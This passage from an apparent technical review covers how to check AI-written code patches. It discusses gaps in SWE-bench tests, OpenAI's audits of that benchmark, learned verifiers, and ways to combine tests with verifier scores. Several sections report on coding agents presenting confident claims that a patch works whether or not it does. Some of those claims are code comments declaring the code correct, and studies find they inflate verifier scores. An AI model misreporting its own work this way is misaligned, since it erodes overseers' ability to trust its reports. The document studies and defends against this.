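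At least one variant survived on 385 of the 500 tasks, or 77%. The model's variants survived on 380 tasks, while variants made by fixed rules survived on only 50, so conventional mutation tools would have missed most of these gaps. The 77% is not an error rate for AI patches, because the variants are artificial and agents might never make the same mistakes. Some survivors may also be equivalent variants that the filters missed.

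In one Django task, an agent made a related mistake. The task was to change the output format of `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, receives escaped text, reverses the escaping and turns web addresses into links. The reference patch updates both functions, but the developers' test checks only the output of `escape()`.

PROBE altered the `urlize()` part of the reference patch, and the altered version still passed the original test, which showed that nothing tested `urlize()`. PROBE then gave the altered version to a model, which wrote a test that runs text through both `escape()` and `urlize()` and checks the final link. The reference patch passes this new test. An agent called Trae had written a patch that changed only `escape()`, and that patch passed the original test but fails the new one.

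Measuring coverage on Trae's patch would not have revealed the gap, because the test ran the only function Trae had changed. The gap is visible only on the reference patch, where the test never ran the new code in `urlize()`. In the seaborn example, the gap was visible only on the generated patch. When a reference exists, it makes sense to measure coverage on both programs.

Li and colleagues examined a random 77 of the tasks with survivors to see why the tests had failed to catch them:

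| Reason | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Too few kinds of input | 43 |
| Some paths through the patch never run | 15 |
| Assertions too weak | 13 |
| Surroundings too clean, such as no existing environment variables | 6 |

A coverage report on the reference would directly show the gap in only the 15 tasks with unrun paths, about a fifth. One weak assertion was in a test for Django's `Paginator`, which splits long lists into pages. The fix was supposed to make `Paginator` return page objects, but the test converted each result to a plain list before comparing the contents, so variants that returned plain lists also passed.

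PROBE keeps a new test only if the reference patch passes it and at least one survivor fails it. The test must also pass on versions of the reference patch rewritten without changing its behavior, for example by renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. A test that fails on one of these versions depends on how the code is written. A model then screens the remaining tests for other signs of dependence on the reference. Of 1,316 generated tests, 1,014 remained, across 211 tasks. On those tasks, average line coverage around the changed code rose from 40.8% to only 51.6%.

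PROBE's new tests rejected 329 previously passing patches from ten leading agents. Two of the researchers read 66 of the rejected patches and found at most one that might have been valid. When Li and colleagues ran UTBoost with the same model, its tests rejected 129 patches, only 14 of which were among PROBE's 329. Because the overlap is so small, each tool probably misses many wrong patches.

### The two stages of SWE-ABS

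SWE-ABS, by Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, has the same lead researcher as UTBoost and goes about the work more aggressively. Its first stage aims at code that the patch affects:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and writes new tests for unusual cases.
2. The model reviews its own tests and loosens any that copy details of the reference, such as the wording of an error message or an order that the issue does not require.
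3. A technique called program slicing finds the relevant code. Starting from each changed line, it traces which other lines in the same function or class supply values to it or use values from it.
4. The model writes further tests for any of these lines that no test has run.

In the second stage, a model writes up to two patches per task that are meant to pass the existing tests but get something wrong. Three models vote on whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference. If a wrong patch passes all the tests from the first stage, a model writes a test to reject it. If an equivalent patch fails, some test is too strict, and a model loosens it. In a random check of 100 of these patches, the models' judgements of equivalence agreed with a human's on 98.

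One wrong patch that passed the existing tests was meant to let astropy, an astronomy library, read a data format whose commands may be in upper or lower case. In this format, the word "NO" marks a missing value. The patch accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", and the existing tests contain only the first two spellings. The tests run every line of the patch, so coverage alone would not have revealed the error.

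Yu and colleagues measured how much each part contributed by counting the tasks on which the new tests rejected at least one passing patch. The initial tests did so on 190 tasks. Adding coverage raised the count to 198, and adding wrong patches raised it to 251. Simply asking a capable model for more tests therefore accounted for most of the total, and the wrong patches added far more than coverage did.

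SWE-ABS rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that the top 30 agents submitted and that passed the original tests. The researchers had first read the new tests for all 500 tasks and, for 53 tasks, revised or removed the parts that were tied to the behaviour of the reference patch. Excluding those 53 tasks lowers the count to 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%.

The paper calls 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is the share of tasks with at least one bad new test. It does not show how often the final tests reject a valid patch. Wu, Feng and colleagues make the same distinction in their review *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (November 2026). A separate reading of 100 rejected patches also does not show how often the tests reject valid patches, because the researchers sorted all 100 into types of error, including 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes,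 and reported no category for patches that might have been correct.

Some of the rejections are debatable. One Django issue is a request to pass the PostgreSQL database password through an environment variable, whose value must be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. SWE-ABS added a test with a password that is not text, and 25 patches without the conversion failed it. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue does not mention such passwords. If Django is supposed to accept them, the original test had a gap, but otherwise the new test checks for behaviour that the specification never required.

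An agent's score depends heavily on the choice of tests. Trae, running on ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, solved 78.8% of SWE-bench Verified under the original tests. With UTBoost's tests, the same patches score between 75.6% and 77.8%, depending on who ran the tool. They score 72.4% with PROBE's tests and 62.2% with SWE-ABS's. SWE-ABS may be catching more faults than the others, rejecting more valid patches, or both. Its score is less certain than PROBE's because nobody has reported how many of the patches it rejected were valid.

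### Tests that require too much

OpenAI's two audits in 2026 found many false rejects. The first covered 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and led OpenAI to stop reporting scores on that benchmark. OpenAI picked those tasks because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised.

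The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 26 they checked for features missing from the task description. The other 7 had miscellaneous problems. The first group includes a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails before any test runs.

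Tests can cover features that the task description omits, as in one task from the mathematics library sympy. The original pull request fixed three issues, but the task description includes only one of them. An agent that fixes only the described issue fails the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, not to the whole benchmark. Even if every task outside the sample were sound, the 82 flawed tasks would make up 16% of SWE-bench Verified. The audit found so few tests that were too weak because models tend to pass tasks with weak tests, so those tasks did not enter the sample.

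OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with a similar design, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents with access to the code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

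The company sorted the faults into four categories: tests that are too strict, descriptions that omit something the tests require, tests that check too little, and descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which engineers chose as the main fault on 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

Some of these broken tasks can still be passed. In the agent-assisted count, about 23% of tasks were broken for reasons other than weak tests. If none of those could be passed, the highest possible score would be about 77%, but the best model had reached 80.3%. Some models must be guessing the unstated requirements or remembering them from training.

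Even the engineers' figure for weak tests looks low beside the results of SWE-ABS. Its new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests on 97 of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. All 150 were tasks that some agent had solved, whereas OpenAI's reviewers looked closely only at tasks that the filter had flagged. The standards also differ, since a test suite can check the main feature adequately and still accept a patch that fails on an unusual input.

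OpenAI designed and ran both audits of these benchmarks, which rank its own models among others. It published the results as company posts without peer review, and it does not report that an independent group repeated either audit. Readers can easily check the pylint and sympy examples against public code, but the overall percentages depend on which tasks the company selected and what its reviewers judged to be a serious fault.

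### Comparing a candidate with a reference

UTBoost compares the behaviour of a candidate program and a reference program on the same inputs, which is known as *differential testing*. This needs no hand-written expected outputs because the reference supplies them. Differences can be hard to interpret because the candidate may be wrong, the reference may be wrong, or the specification may allow both results.

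Wu and colleagues reviewed 33 studies and audits of how researchers decide that a patch is correct. One of these, PatchDiff, examined 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. Running all the projects' developer tests, not just those the benchmark uses, showed that 68 of the patches were wrong. Generated comparison tests found 260 patches that behaved differently from the reference, and 215 of those had passed the developer tests.

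The PatchDiff researchers then inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. The share of wrong patches in the sample could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 95%. Treating every difference as a fault would count all 77 as wrong, including the 4 judged correct.

An older study of Java bugs had a clearer outcome. It ran generated tests on 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct, and found 16 disagreements between a patch and the reference. Inspection showed that 10 of the patches were wrong and that the other 6 disagreements were false alarms, some caused by inputs that the specification did not allow and others by quirks of the reference.

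A developer fixing a new bug has no reference patch, so they can't use PROBE, SWE-ABS or UTBoost in their present form. The old version of the program can serve as a reference for behaviour that should stay the same, but not for behaviour the patch is supposed to change. Wu and colleagues note that tests copied from a faulty program's output can preserve the fault.

### A procedure for repairing tests

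A developer can put these methods together in roughly the following order.

1. Confirm that the tests actually run and that the log records each result correctly.
2. Measure coverage on the candidates, and on a reference if there is one. Write a test for any changed line or branch that no test runs.
3. Make mutants of the most trusted program, using both simple edits and plausible mistakes written by a model. For each survivor, decide whether it is equivalent, different in a way that the specification allows, or wrong. Only a wrong survivor calls for a new test.
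4. Add values at the edges of what the specification allows. For the odd-number task these include a list with one number, zero, −1 and a very large odd number.
5. Add property-based tests.
6. Compare the candidates with a reference on many valid inputs, and check each difference against the specification.
7. Run the enlarged test suite on several programs known to be correct. If one fails, loosen or remove the test responsible.

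A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a tool generates inputs that might break it. In the odd-number task, changing the sign of every number in the list should change the sign of the answer. With Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, the rule looks like this, where `f` is the candidate:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1))
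def test_signs(xs):
    assert f([-x for x in xs]) == -f(xs)
```

Candidate C breaks the rule on a list containing only 1, because it returns 1 for that list but 0 for a list containing only −1. Nobody had to think of negative numbers as a special case or work out an expected sum. The setting `min_size=1` excludes empty lists, which the specification doesn't allow.

Candidate B, which never checks whether numbers are odd, satisfies this rule. So does the program that loses very large odd numbers, because it loses their negatives too. A second rule could expose that program: adding 2 to an odd number at the start of the list should raise the answer by 2. This test works only if the tool happens to generate a large enough number, so it is still worth keeping the hand-picked edge values from step 4.

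The correct programs in step 7 should differ wherever the specification leaves a choice. Suppose a new test requires an answer of 0 for an empty list. Candidate A passes, as would a copy of A with renamed variables or a different kind of loop, so the test looks sound. Another correct program might raise an error on an empty list, and only a program like that shows that the test is too strict. PROBE's automatic rewrites have the same limitation as the copies of A, since they keep every error message and default value of the reference.

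Writing tests that accept every correct program and reject every wrong one is hard. SWEPatchTest, another study that Wu and colleagues reviewed, tried generated tests on 619 tasks with a large pool of AI patches. In the best configuration, the tests failed on the old code and passed on the reference solution for 59% of tasks. They also classified every sampled patch correctly for only 9% of tasks. The benchmarks' own tests determined which patches were labeled correct, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been errors in the labels.

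Once the tests are repaired, developers should keep some of them away from the model that writes the code, because a test that has guided the writing of a patch is weaker evidence that the patch is correct. In an experiment on 449 tasks, 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches passed a set of generated tests, but 50 of them (22%) failed the hidden tests. After the model revised its patches using feedback from the generated tests, 251 passed those tests, but 64 of them (25%) failed the hidden ones. With GPT-4o, the share of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose from 33% to 36%. These increases are small and come from one setup.

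## Scoring candidates with a learned verifier

A learned verifier can score candidates when tests can't run because there is no working installation of the project, or when several candidates pass every test, as often happens. Its score is only an estimate, and how far to rely on it depends on the verifier's training data.

### How training produces a score

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a verifier for coding agents in four steps:

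1. **Collect candidates.** Qwen3-Coder and Claude 4 models attempted tasks from four collections of repository problems. The researchers kept each *trajectory*, the full record of an agent's messages, commands, command outputs and edits.
2. **Label them.** They ran the fail-to-pass tests on each attempt and labelled it YES if it passed and NO if it failed.
3. **Fit a model.** They trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to read a trajectory and output the right label.
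4. **Read the score.** For a new trajectory, the model assigns log-probabilities l_y to YES and l_n to NO, and the score is

exp(l_y) / (exp(l_y) + exp(l_n))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.72 and NO a probability of 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words, the score is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18), or 0.8.

Choosing the attempt that the verifier scored highest out of 32 raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0%, and that of the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. When the verifier was trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories, selection could get worse as the number of attempts grew, because a single wrong attempt with a very high score is enough to displace a correct one. Selection improved with more training data until gains levelled off at about 25,000 trajectories. The verifier also had to read long inputs, since a version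 limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the trajectories.

### Wrong labels from incomplete tests

A verifier trained this way estimates the probability that a candidate passes the tests. Let c be the probability that a candidate is correct, a the share of wrong candidates that the tests accept, and r the share of correct candidates that they reject. The probability of a YES label is then

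c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a

With a = 0.2 and r = 0.05, a candidate with a 10% chance of being correct has a 27.5% chance of a YES label, so a verifier that had learned the labels perfectly would score it at 0.275.

The errors are also systematic. If the labels come from the three examples in the odd-number task, candidate C and every other program that fails only on negative numbers get a YES, and more training data labeled this way strengthens the mistake. An overly strict test causes the opposite error. In the pylint task, the test requires an unstated function name, so every valid patch that uses another name gets a NO.

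A verifier that repeats the tests' mistakes looks accurate when it is measured against the same tests. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that most training tasks come from automated pipelines that don't check test quality. They also mention only fail-to-pass tests in the labelling step. If pass-to-pass tests weren't used, a patch that fixed the issue but broke something else would have counted as correct.

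### Scoring the code alone

In *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022) built an early verifier, CodeRanker, from CodeBERT, a small model that reads at most 512 tokens. CodeRanker received only the task description and the program. To train it, they sampled 100 programs for each task and labelled them with unit tests. Some versions also learned to predict how a program would fail, such as with a type error or a list of the wrong length, and this improved the ranking.

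Choosing CodeRanker's top-ranked program raised Codex's success rate on the validation problems from 26% to 39.6%. These problems were favourable because they included only those for which Codex wrote at least one correct program in 100. On the separate test set, the rate rose from 3.8% to just 4.5%, while perfect selection would have reached 24.1%. The share of selected programs that ran without an error rose much more, from 59.6% to 73.4%. CodeRanker was evidently far better at detecting programs that crash than programs that return wrong answers.

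Scoring a program with the verifier took little compute, since it needed only one pass through a small model. Nobody had to install the project's dependencies or risk running harmful code.

### Scoring the whole record of work

A patch of a few lines doesn't show which files an agent read or whether it tested its work. In March 2026 OpenHands, which develops an open-source coding agent, released a "critic", a verifier that reads the agent's whole trajectory.

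Most real coding sessions have no trusted tests to supply labels, so Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, used what later happened to the code instead. They split real sessions into about 152,000 segments, each from a user's request to the point where the agent reported that it had finished. For about 4% of segments, they could calculate *code survival*, the share of the lines the agent added or changed that remained in the final merged version. OpenAI's o3 model also labelled every segment for 24 behavioural features, such as misunderstanding the request or testing too little. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict both survival and these features.

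Code survival is a rough proxy for correctness, because unnoticed bugs survive and developers may delete correct code when plans change.

On held-out sessions, the critic's AUC for predicting survival was 0.69. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A critic trained only on benchmark attempts scored 0.45, slightly worse than chance. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) also reports an AUC of 0.58 for a critic trained on whether the pull request was merged, and concludes that survival is the better training signal. The full results support that conclusion less clearly. Without the behavioural features, the AUCs were 0.65 for survival and 0.64 for merging. With them, two other ways of training on survival gave only 0.51 and 0.54.

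Wang and colleagues also tested selection on SWE-bench Verified, with four attempts per task from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. On the 148 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, the critic chose a correct one 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. A perfect selector would have scored 100% on these tasks, so the critic closed 38% of the gap between random and perfect selection. Its choice makes no difference on the other 352 tasks, so across the whole benchmark the gain over random choice is about 4.7 percentage points.

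The critic takes about 1.1 seconds per segment, while o3 took 17 seconds to fill in the same features. The critic is fast enough to score each attempt as it finishes, so sampling can stop at the first one above 0.5. Wang and colleagues report that this rule used 1.35 attempts on average and beat random choice by 17.7 points. But the benchmark-trained critic also gained 12.9 points under the same rule, even though it did worse than random when choosing among eight attempts. The early-stopping result is so far only weak evidence that the critic can tell good attempts from bad ones.

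A developer also can't tell from a low score what is wrong. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter verifier, trained on whole trajectories, that outputs reasons with its verdict. A person can check those reasons against the code.

### Exploring the repository

A verifier with access to the repository can look up code that the agent never opened. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 tools for searching and reading files but did not let it run the project's code. They did not train the model. Their prompt template requires it to state what each patch changes and trace what each test would do before reaching a conclusion.

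One example is a Django patch that formats years with two digits. It contains the call `format(self.data.year, "04d")`, which looks like a call to Python's built-in `format`. With an ordinary prompt, the model treated it as the built-in and judged the patch equivalent to a working one. With the template, the model searched for the definition and found that the same file defines its own `format`, which takes a date. The patch passes it a number and crashes.

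On 200 patches from another agent, half of them correct, the model was right 93.0% of the time with the template, 87.0% when it explored without the template, and 86.0% in a single reply without exploring. The template nearly doubled the number of steps per patch, from about 20 to 38.

The model predicted the results of known tests without running them, and it was given the reference patch and the code of the fail-to-pass tests, so the 93% does not apply to a new bug. The method is more useful for training coding models, where setting up thousands of projects to run their tests is expensive.

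### Writing and running tests

A verifier can also write and run a test for a patch, but a test that would have passed without the patch gives no evidence that the patch fixed anything. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore run each test with and without the patch. A search procedure built on this check solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified, using about half as many agent steps as a procedure that sampled eight attempts and solved 46.8%. Without the second run, the search procedure solved 47.4%.

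They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write both patches and tests. It first learned by imitating earlier trajectories, which is supervised training. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model earned rewards for its own attempts. The training used mutants as follows:

1. The model writes a patch and a test for an issue.
2. Fixed rules and a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, produce mutants of the patch.
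3. The training program runs the benchmark's tests on the mutants and discards any that pass, since they might be correct. It adds failed patches from the model's other attempts at the issue.
4. It runs the model's test on all of these wrong programs. The test catches one only if an assertion fails, so crashes don't count.
5. The model earns a reward equal to the share caught, plus 0.5 if the test catches them all. It loses 0.5 if the test accepts the model's own patch when that patch is wrong, and 0.25 if the test rejects it when it is correct.

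A correct patch earns a further 3 points, enough to outweigh everything else. Individual assertions that catch mutants also earn extra credit during training. Assertions that catch the same mutant split the credit, so repeating a check adds little.

The median number of assertions per test rose from 0 after supervised training to 11 after reinforcement learning. On a fixed set of patches, the final verifier rejected 87.4% of the wrong ones, compared with 73.0% after supervised training alone and 78.0% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct patches. It also accepted 80% of the correct ones, up from 72% after supervised training, so it had not simply become stricter.

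Every verifier judged the same set of patches, so better patches could not explain that result. When Mohsin and colleagues also replaced only the verifier and kept the original model as the patch writer, the share of issues solved rose from 31.9% to 36.5%. Replacing both the patch writer and the verifier raised it to 43.0%.

The verifier did worse on mistakes that differed from those in its training. These are the percentages of wrong programs rejected:

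| Source of the wrong programs | Supervised training | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation rules used in training | 80 | 91 |
| Mutation rules not used in training | 73 | 84 |
| Mutants from a model not used in training | 68 | 79 |
| Real mistakes by other code generators | 62 | 74 |

The last row is closest to ordinary use, and there the verifier still accepts about a quarter of the wrong patches.

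When most candidates are wrong, a verifier that accepts even a small share of the wrong ones lets through many bad patches. Mohsin and colleagues report that only 41.7% of the patches their verifier accepted were correct. This is consistent with a set in which about one patch in ten is correct. Out of 1,000 such patches, the verifier would accept 80 of the 100 correct ones and about 113 of the 900 wrong ones.

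"Correct" again means a patch passed the benchmark's tests. Step 3 discards any faulty mutant that those tests miss, so the model gets no reward for catching it. Under step 5, the model even loses reward if its test rejects a wrong patch that the benchmark accepts. The training therefore does little to encourage checks for faults that the benchmark's tests miss.

### Confident wording

An agent often finishes by explaining why its patch works, whether or not it does. *R2E-Gym* (2025) found that its verifier relied heavily on such explanations instead of the patch. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested models as judges of programs in five languages and found that they were also more likely to judge code favourably if it contained comments declaring it correct, claims of authority or longer variable names. Larger models were not reliably more resistant.

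A developer can test whether an agent's wording raises the verifier's scores by scoring each candidate twice, once with the agent's commentary and code comments and once without them. Both versions should keep the command outputs, which contain real evidence. If wrong candidates score much lower without the commentary, the wording was raising their scores. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) uses a similar matched design, in which the attempt and its label stay fixed and only the evidence shown to the verifier changes.

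The reverse test keeps the commentary and swaps in a patch known to be wrong. If the score hardly changes, it depends little on the patch. Another easy test adds a comment to candidate C saying that it handles negative numbers. Any increase in its score is a mistake, because the program still behaves the same way. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) defines robustness as verdicts staying the same when a change does not affect meaning.

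### Incomplete tracing

A verifier that doesn't run the code can miss a fault by failing to follow the program far enough. Ugare and Chandra also tried their template on 170 difficult pairs of patches, and the model gave 19 wrong answers. In about half of these, it judged two patches equivalent when only one passed the tests, usually because it had not traced every relevant path or had missed an assertion. In other experiments, it guessed what a library function did from the function's name, or found a real difference but dismissed it as unimportant.

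Long explanations can contain the same error. In one answer about a codebase, the model traced five functions and reported that a case was unhandled, but later code handled it.

Pairs of programs that differ by one fault, such as candidates A and C, can expose this weakness. The test measures how often the verifier scores the program without the fault higher, and random scoring would do so for 50% of pairs. Some faults should be in the changed lines, some in functions that those lines call, and some in other files. If the verifier does well on nearby faults and poorly on distant ones, it isn't tracing the code far enough. Other pairs should differ only by a harmless edit, such as a renamed variable, and the two programs in each of these pairs should get nearly equal scores.

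### Poor calibration

A verifier is *calibrated* if its scores match how often candidates are correct, so that about 80% of the candidates scored near 0.8 are correct. An uncalibrated verifier can still be used to choose the best candidate for a task if it ranks the candidates correctly, but deciding whether to accept that candidate requires calibrated scores.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It sorts candidates into bands by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share correct in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of candidates in each band. Suppose one band has 100 candidates with an average score of 0.9, and 60 of them are correct, while another has 300 candidates with an average score of 0.2, and 60 of them are correct. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the error is (100 × 0.3 + 300 × 0)/400, or 0.075.

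Someone who accepts every candidate in the upper band, expecting 10% to be wrong, will find that 40% are. The calibration test should therefore report the upper band separately. It should also cover the candidates actually selected, because choosing the highest of 32 scores favours candidates whose scores are too high.

Shum and colleagues compared two early verifiers that improved selection by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points. However, one had three times the other's calibration error and an AUC 0.095 lower. When the researchers used each verifier's scores as rewards for training a coding model, training with the less calibrated one became unstable and collapsed. More training data kept improving calibration after it had mostly stopped improving selection. A verifier trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000.

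With enough labelled candidates, a developer can correct the scores by replacing each one with the success rate observed for similar scores. This doesn't change how the candidates rank, so it can make accepting a candidate safer but can't improve the choice among them.

### A new code generator or domain

A verifier may learn patterns specific to the models that produced its training data. Wang and colleagues trained one critic on outcomes alone. It beat random choice by 7.0 points when choosing among four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did 8.1 points worse than random with attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. The released type of critic, which also learned the behavioural features, beat random choice by 3.9 points on Sonnet and 2.6 on Opus. But another version trained with those features did 1.2 points worse than random on Opus.

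A verifier's calibration can also vary with the model whose attempts it scores. When Shum and colleagues tested an older verifier, its calibration error was 0.164 on one model's attempts and 0.283 on another's. Using the same model to write and judge code is also risky. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that models may prefer outputs that resemble their own.

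Developers can test whether a learned verifier generalizes by leaving one code generator and one group of projects out of its training data and reporting the results on each separately. Someone using a ready-made verifier can instead check it against a labeled sample of candidates from their own agent and projects. They need to repeat this check when they change the agent's model, since the earlier results may no longer apply.

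### Using scores when there are no tests

Suppose a project has no tests, and a verifier gives five candidates scores of 0.94, 0.81, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.10. If the verifier has ranked candidates well on similar work, the scores are a reasonable guide to which one a person should review first. If all five had scored below 0.2, generating more candidates or clarifying the task would make sense before anyone reviewed any of them.

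The first candidate may still be wrong despite its score, because all five may share a misreading of the task. A score of 0.94 can be read as a 94% chance of being correct only if someone has checked the verifier's scores on similar candidates. That check needs labels for which candidates are correct, and a project without tests doesn't already have them. People have to supply them by closely reviewing a sample of candidates or writing tests for a few tasks.

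If reviewers examine 50 selected candidates with scores above 0.9 and find 10 wrong, the best estimate of the probability that the next such candidate is correct is about 0.8, whatever its exact score. Under the earlier acceptance rule, that is high enough to use the candidate without further checks only if the damage from a wrong program would be less than four times the benefit of a correct one.

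## Combining tests with learned verifiers

A learned verifier can rank programs that have the same test results, and tests can catch programs that the verifier scores too highly. Using both should work better than using either alone if they make different mistakes.

The clearest evidence comes from *R2E-Gym* (April 2025), in which a 32-billion-parameter coding agent attempted every task in SWE-bench Verified 26 times. A second agent of the same size wrote new tests, and a 14-billion-parameter verifier scored the full record of each attempt. The test-based method also used the project's existing tests as *regression tests*, which check that old behaviour still works.

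| Selection method | Tasks solved | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% | 0% |
| Learned verifier alone | 42.8% | 28% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% | 31% |
| Both | 51.0% | 55% |
| Perfect selection | 64.4% | 100% |

Each method alone levelled off at about 43% as the number of attempts grew, so extra attempts could not have closed the difference.

### Why each method fell short

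The generated tests seldom distinguished correct patches from wrong ones. The researchers called a test distinguishing if the best result among the correct patches differed from the best result among the wrong ones, so a test didn't qualify if at least one patch of each kind passed it. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests were distinguishing. Many tests passed even on the unpatched code, so they didn't reproduce the bug, and many others failed on the correct patch because they contained bugs of their own.

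A few tests were *toxic*, meaning that they passed a wrong candidate and failed a correct one. *R2E-Gym* used a stricter definition, under which a toxic test passes some wrong patch and fails every correct patch. Such tests were rare, but on some tasks they made up as much as 10% of a task's tests. That is a large share when few tests distinguish between patches. If 20% of a task's tests distinguish and 10% are toxic, half of the tests that could affect the choice favour a wrong patch.

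The verifier had a different weakness, as the agent's commentary may have misled it. A version trained on only the final patch had a success rate of 37.6%, compared with 42.8% for the version that saw the full record. This drop alone doesn't prove that the commentary misled the verifier, because the full record also includes command outputs, which are real evidence. One sympy task makes that explanation more plausible. The verifier approved a wrong patch after giving the most attention (the weight a model places on each part of its input) to two passages in which the agent claimed that the fix worked and handled edge cases. However, attention is only an indirect sign of what determines a model's answer.

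Tests and learned verifiers cover each other's weaknesses. Confident wording can sway a verifier but has no effect on a test result. When candidates tie on the tests, the verifier can usually still rank them because its scores are rarely exactly equal.

Adding only regression tests to the verifier raised its success rate from 42.9% to 47.4%, and adding the generated tests as well raised it to 51.0%. When the generated tests came instead from Agentless, an older system that writes tests without exploring the project, the combination solved 48.8%. In one comparison, extra tests were a better use of compute than extra patches. Going from 16 to 21 patch attempts per task raised the success rate from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test-writing agent raised it to 49.3%.

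These models are now old. GPT-5.4 nano, the small OpenAI model that Sunkaraneni and colleagues used, solves nearly twice as many of the same tasks in one attempt. A stronger agent's mistakes may be harder for both methods to catch, so the gain may differ in size for current systems.

### A rule for adding the two scores

*R2E-Gym* combines its evidence in three steps:

1. Keep the n candidates with the highest verifier scores.
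2. Run the regression tests on them. A candidate that passes fewer than the best one gets no credit for generated tests.
3. Add the number of generated tests passed to the verifier score, and select the candidate with the highest total.

Suppose that n is 3 and that four patches do equally well on the regression tests:

| Patch | Verifier score | Generated tests passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
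| P | 0.9 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Q | 0.8 | 8 | 8.8 |
| R | 0.7 | 8 | 8.7 |
| S | 0.4 | 9 | excluded |

Q wins, and P finishes last of the three despite having the highest verifier score. The verifier score lies between 0 and 1, so among the shortlisted patches it can only break ties in the test results.

Without the shortlist, S would have won with a score of 9.4. Excluding S is right if the ninth test is toxic, but if that test caught a real fault in Q and R, the shortlist removed the only correct patch. In the experiment, the shortlist raised the success rate from 49.8% to 51.0%, a difference of six tasks out of 500. This difference is weak support for the shortlist, and much weaker than the support for using both kinds of evidence.

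### Multiplying probabilities

An earlier paper, *LEVER* (Ni, Iyer and colleagues, 2023), trained a verifier to estimate the probability that a program is correct from the request, the program and the result of running it. The method multiplied this estimate by the generator's probability of writing that program, then added up the products for all programs that return the same result.

Their example is a database question about how many students are between 20 and 30 years old:

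| Query | Result | Generator | Verifier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the names | John, … | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Count the names | 5 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Count the rows | 5 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Use a column that doesn't exist | error | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The generator's most probable query returns names when the question asks for a number. The two counting queries have the highest combined score, 0.35, so one of them is selected. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, LEVER selected a correct program 68.9% of the time with a version of Codex, compared with 60.2% for choosing the most probable program that ran without an error.

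Adding up the products can let many programs with the same fault outscore a single correct one, a weakness shared by other methods that group programs by behaviour. The generator's probability is also less useful than it seemed in 2021, when choosing by average probability helped Codex. In *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, Ramesh and Huang (2026) tried a similar rule with two newer models on LiveCodeBench, and it did no better than taking the first sample.

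### Running tests before the verifier

*Satori-SWE* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order used in *R2E-Gym* by applying tests before the learned verifier. It discards every patch that fails a regression test, ranks the rest by how many of five generated tests they pass, and uses a learned verifier to choose between the top two.

With the four patches above, the tests would keep S and either Q or R. The verifier would then reject S because it scored 0.4. Neither procedure selects S here, but in general the order matters when a step keeps only the top few candidates.

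If no patch passes both kinds of test, the procedure of Zeng and colleagues uses the verifier to select one from the full set. This can't lower a benchmark score, because returning no patch counts as a failure anyway. In real use, it could deliver a patch that the regression tests have already shown to break something, so returning no patch would usually be better.

The system solved 41.6% of SWE-bench Verified with 50 candidates, compared with 35.8% for one attempt. It also revised its patches over several rounds, so the gain can't be attributed to selection alone. With ten candidates per task, selection took an average of 92.8 seconds with unit tests and 18.1 seconds with the verifier.

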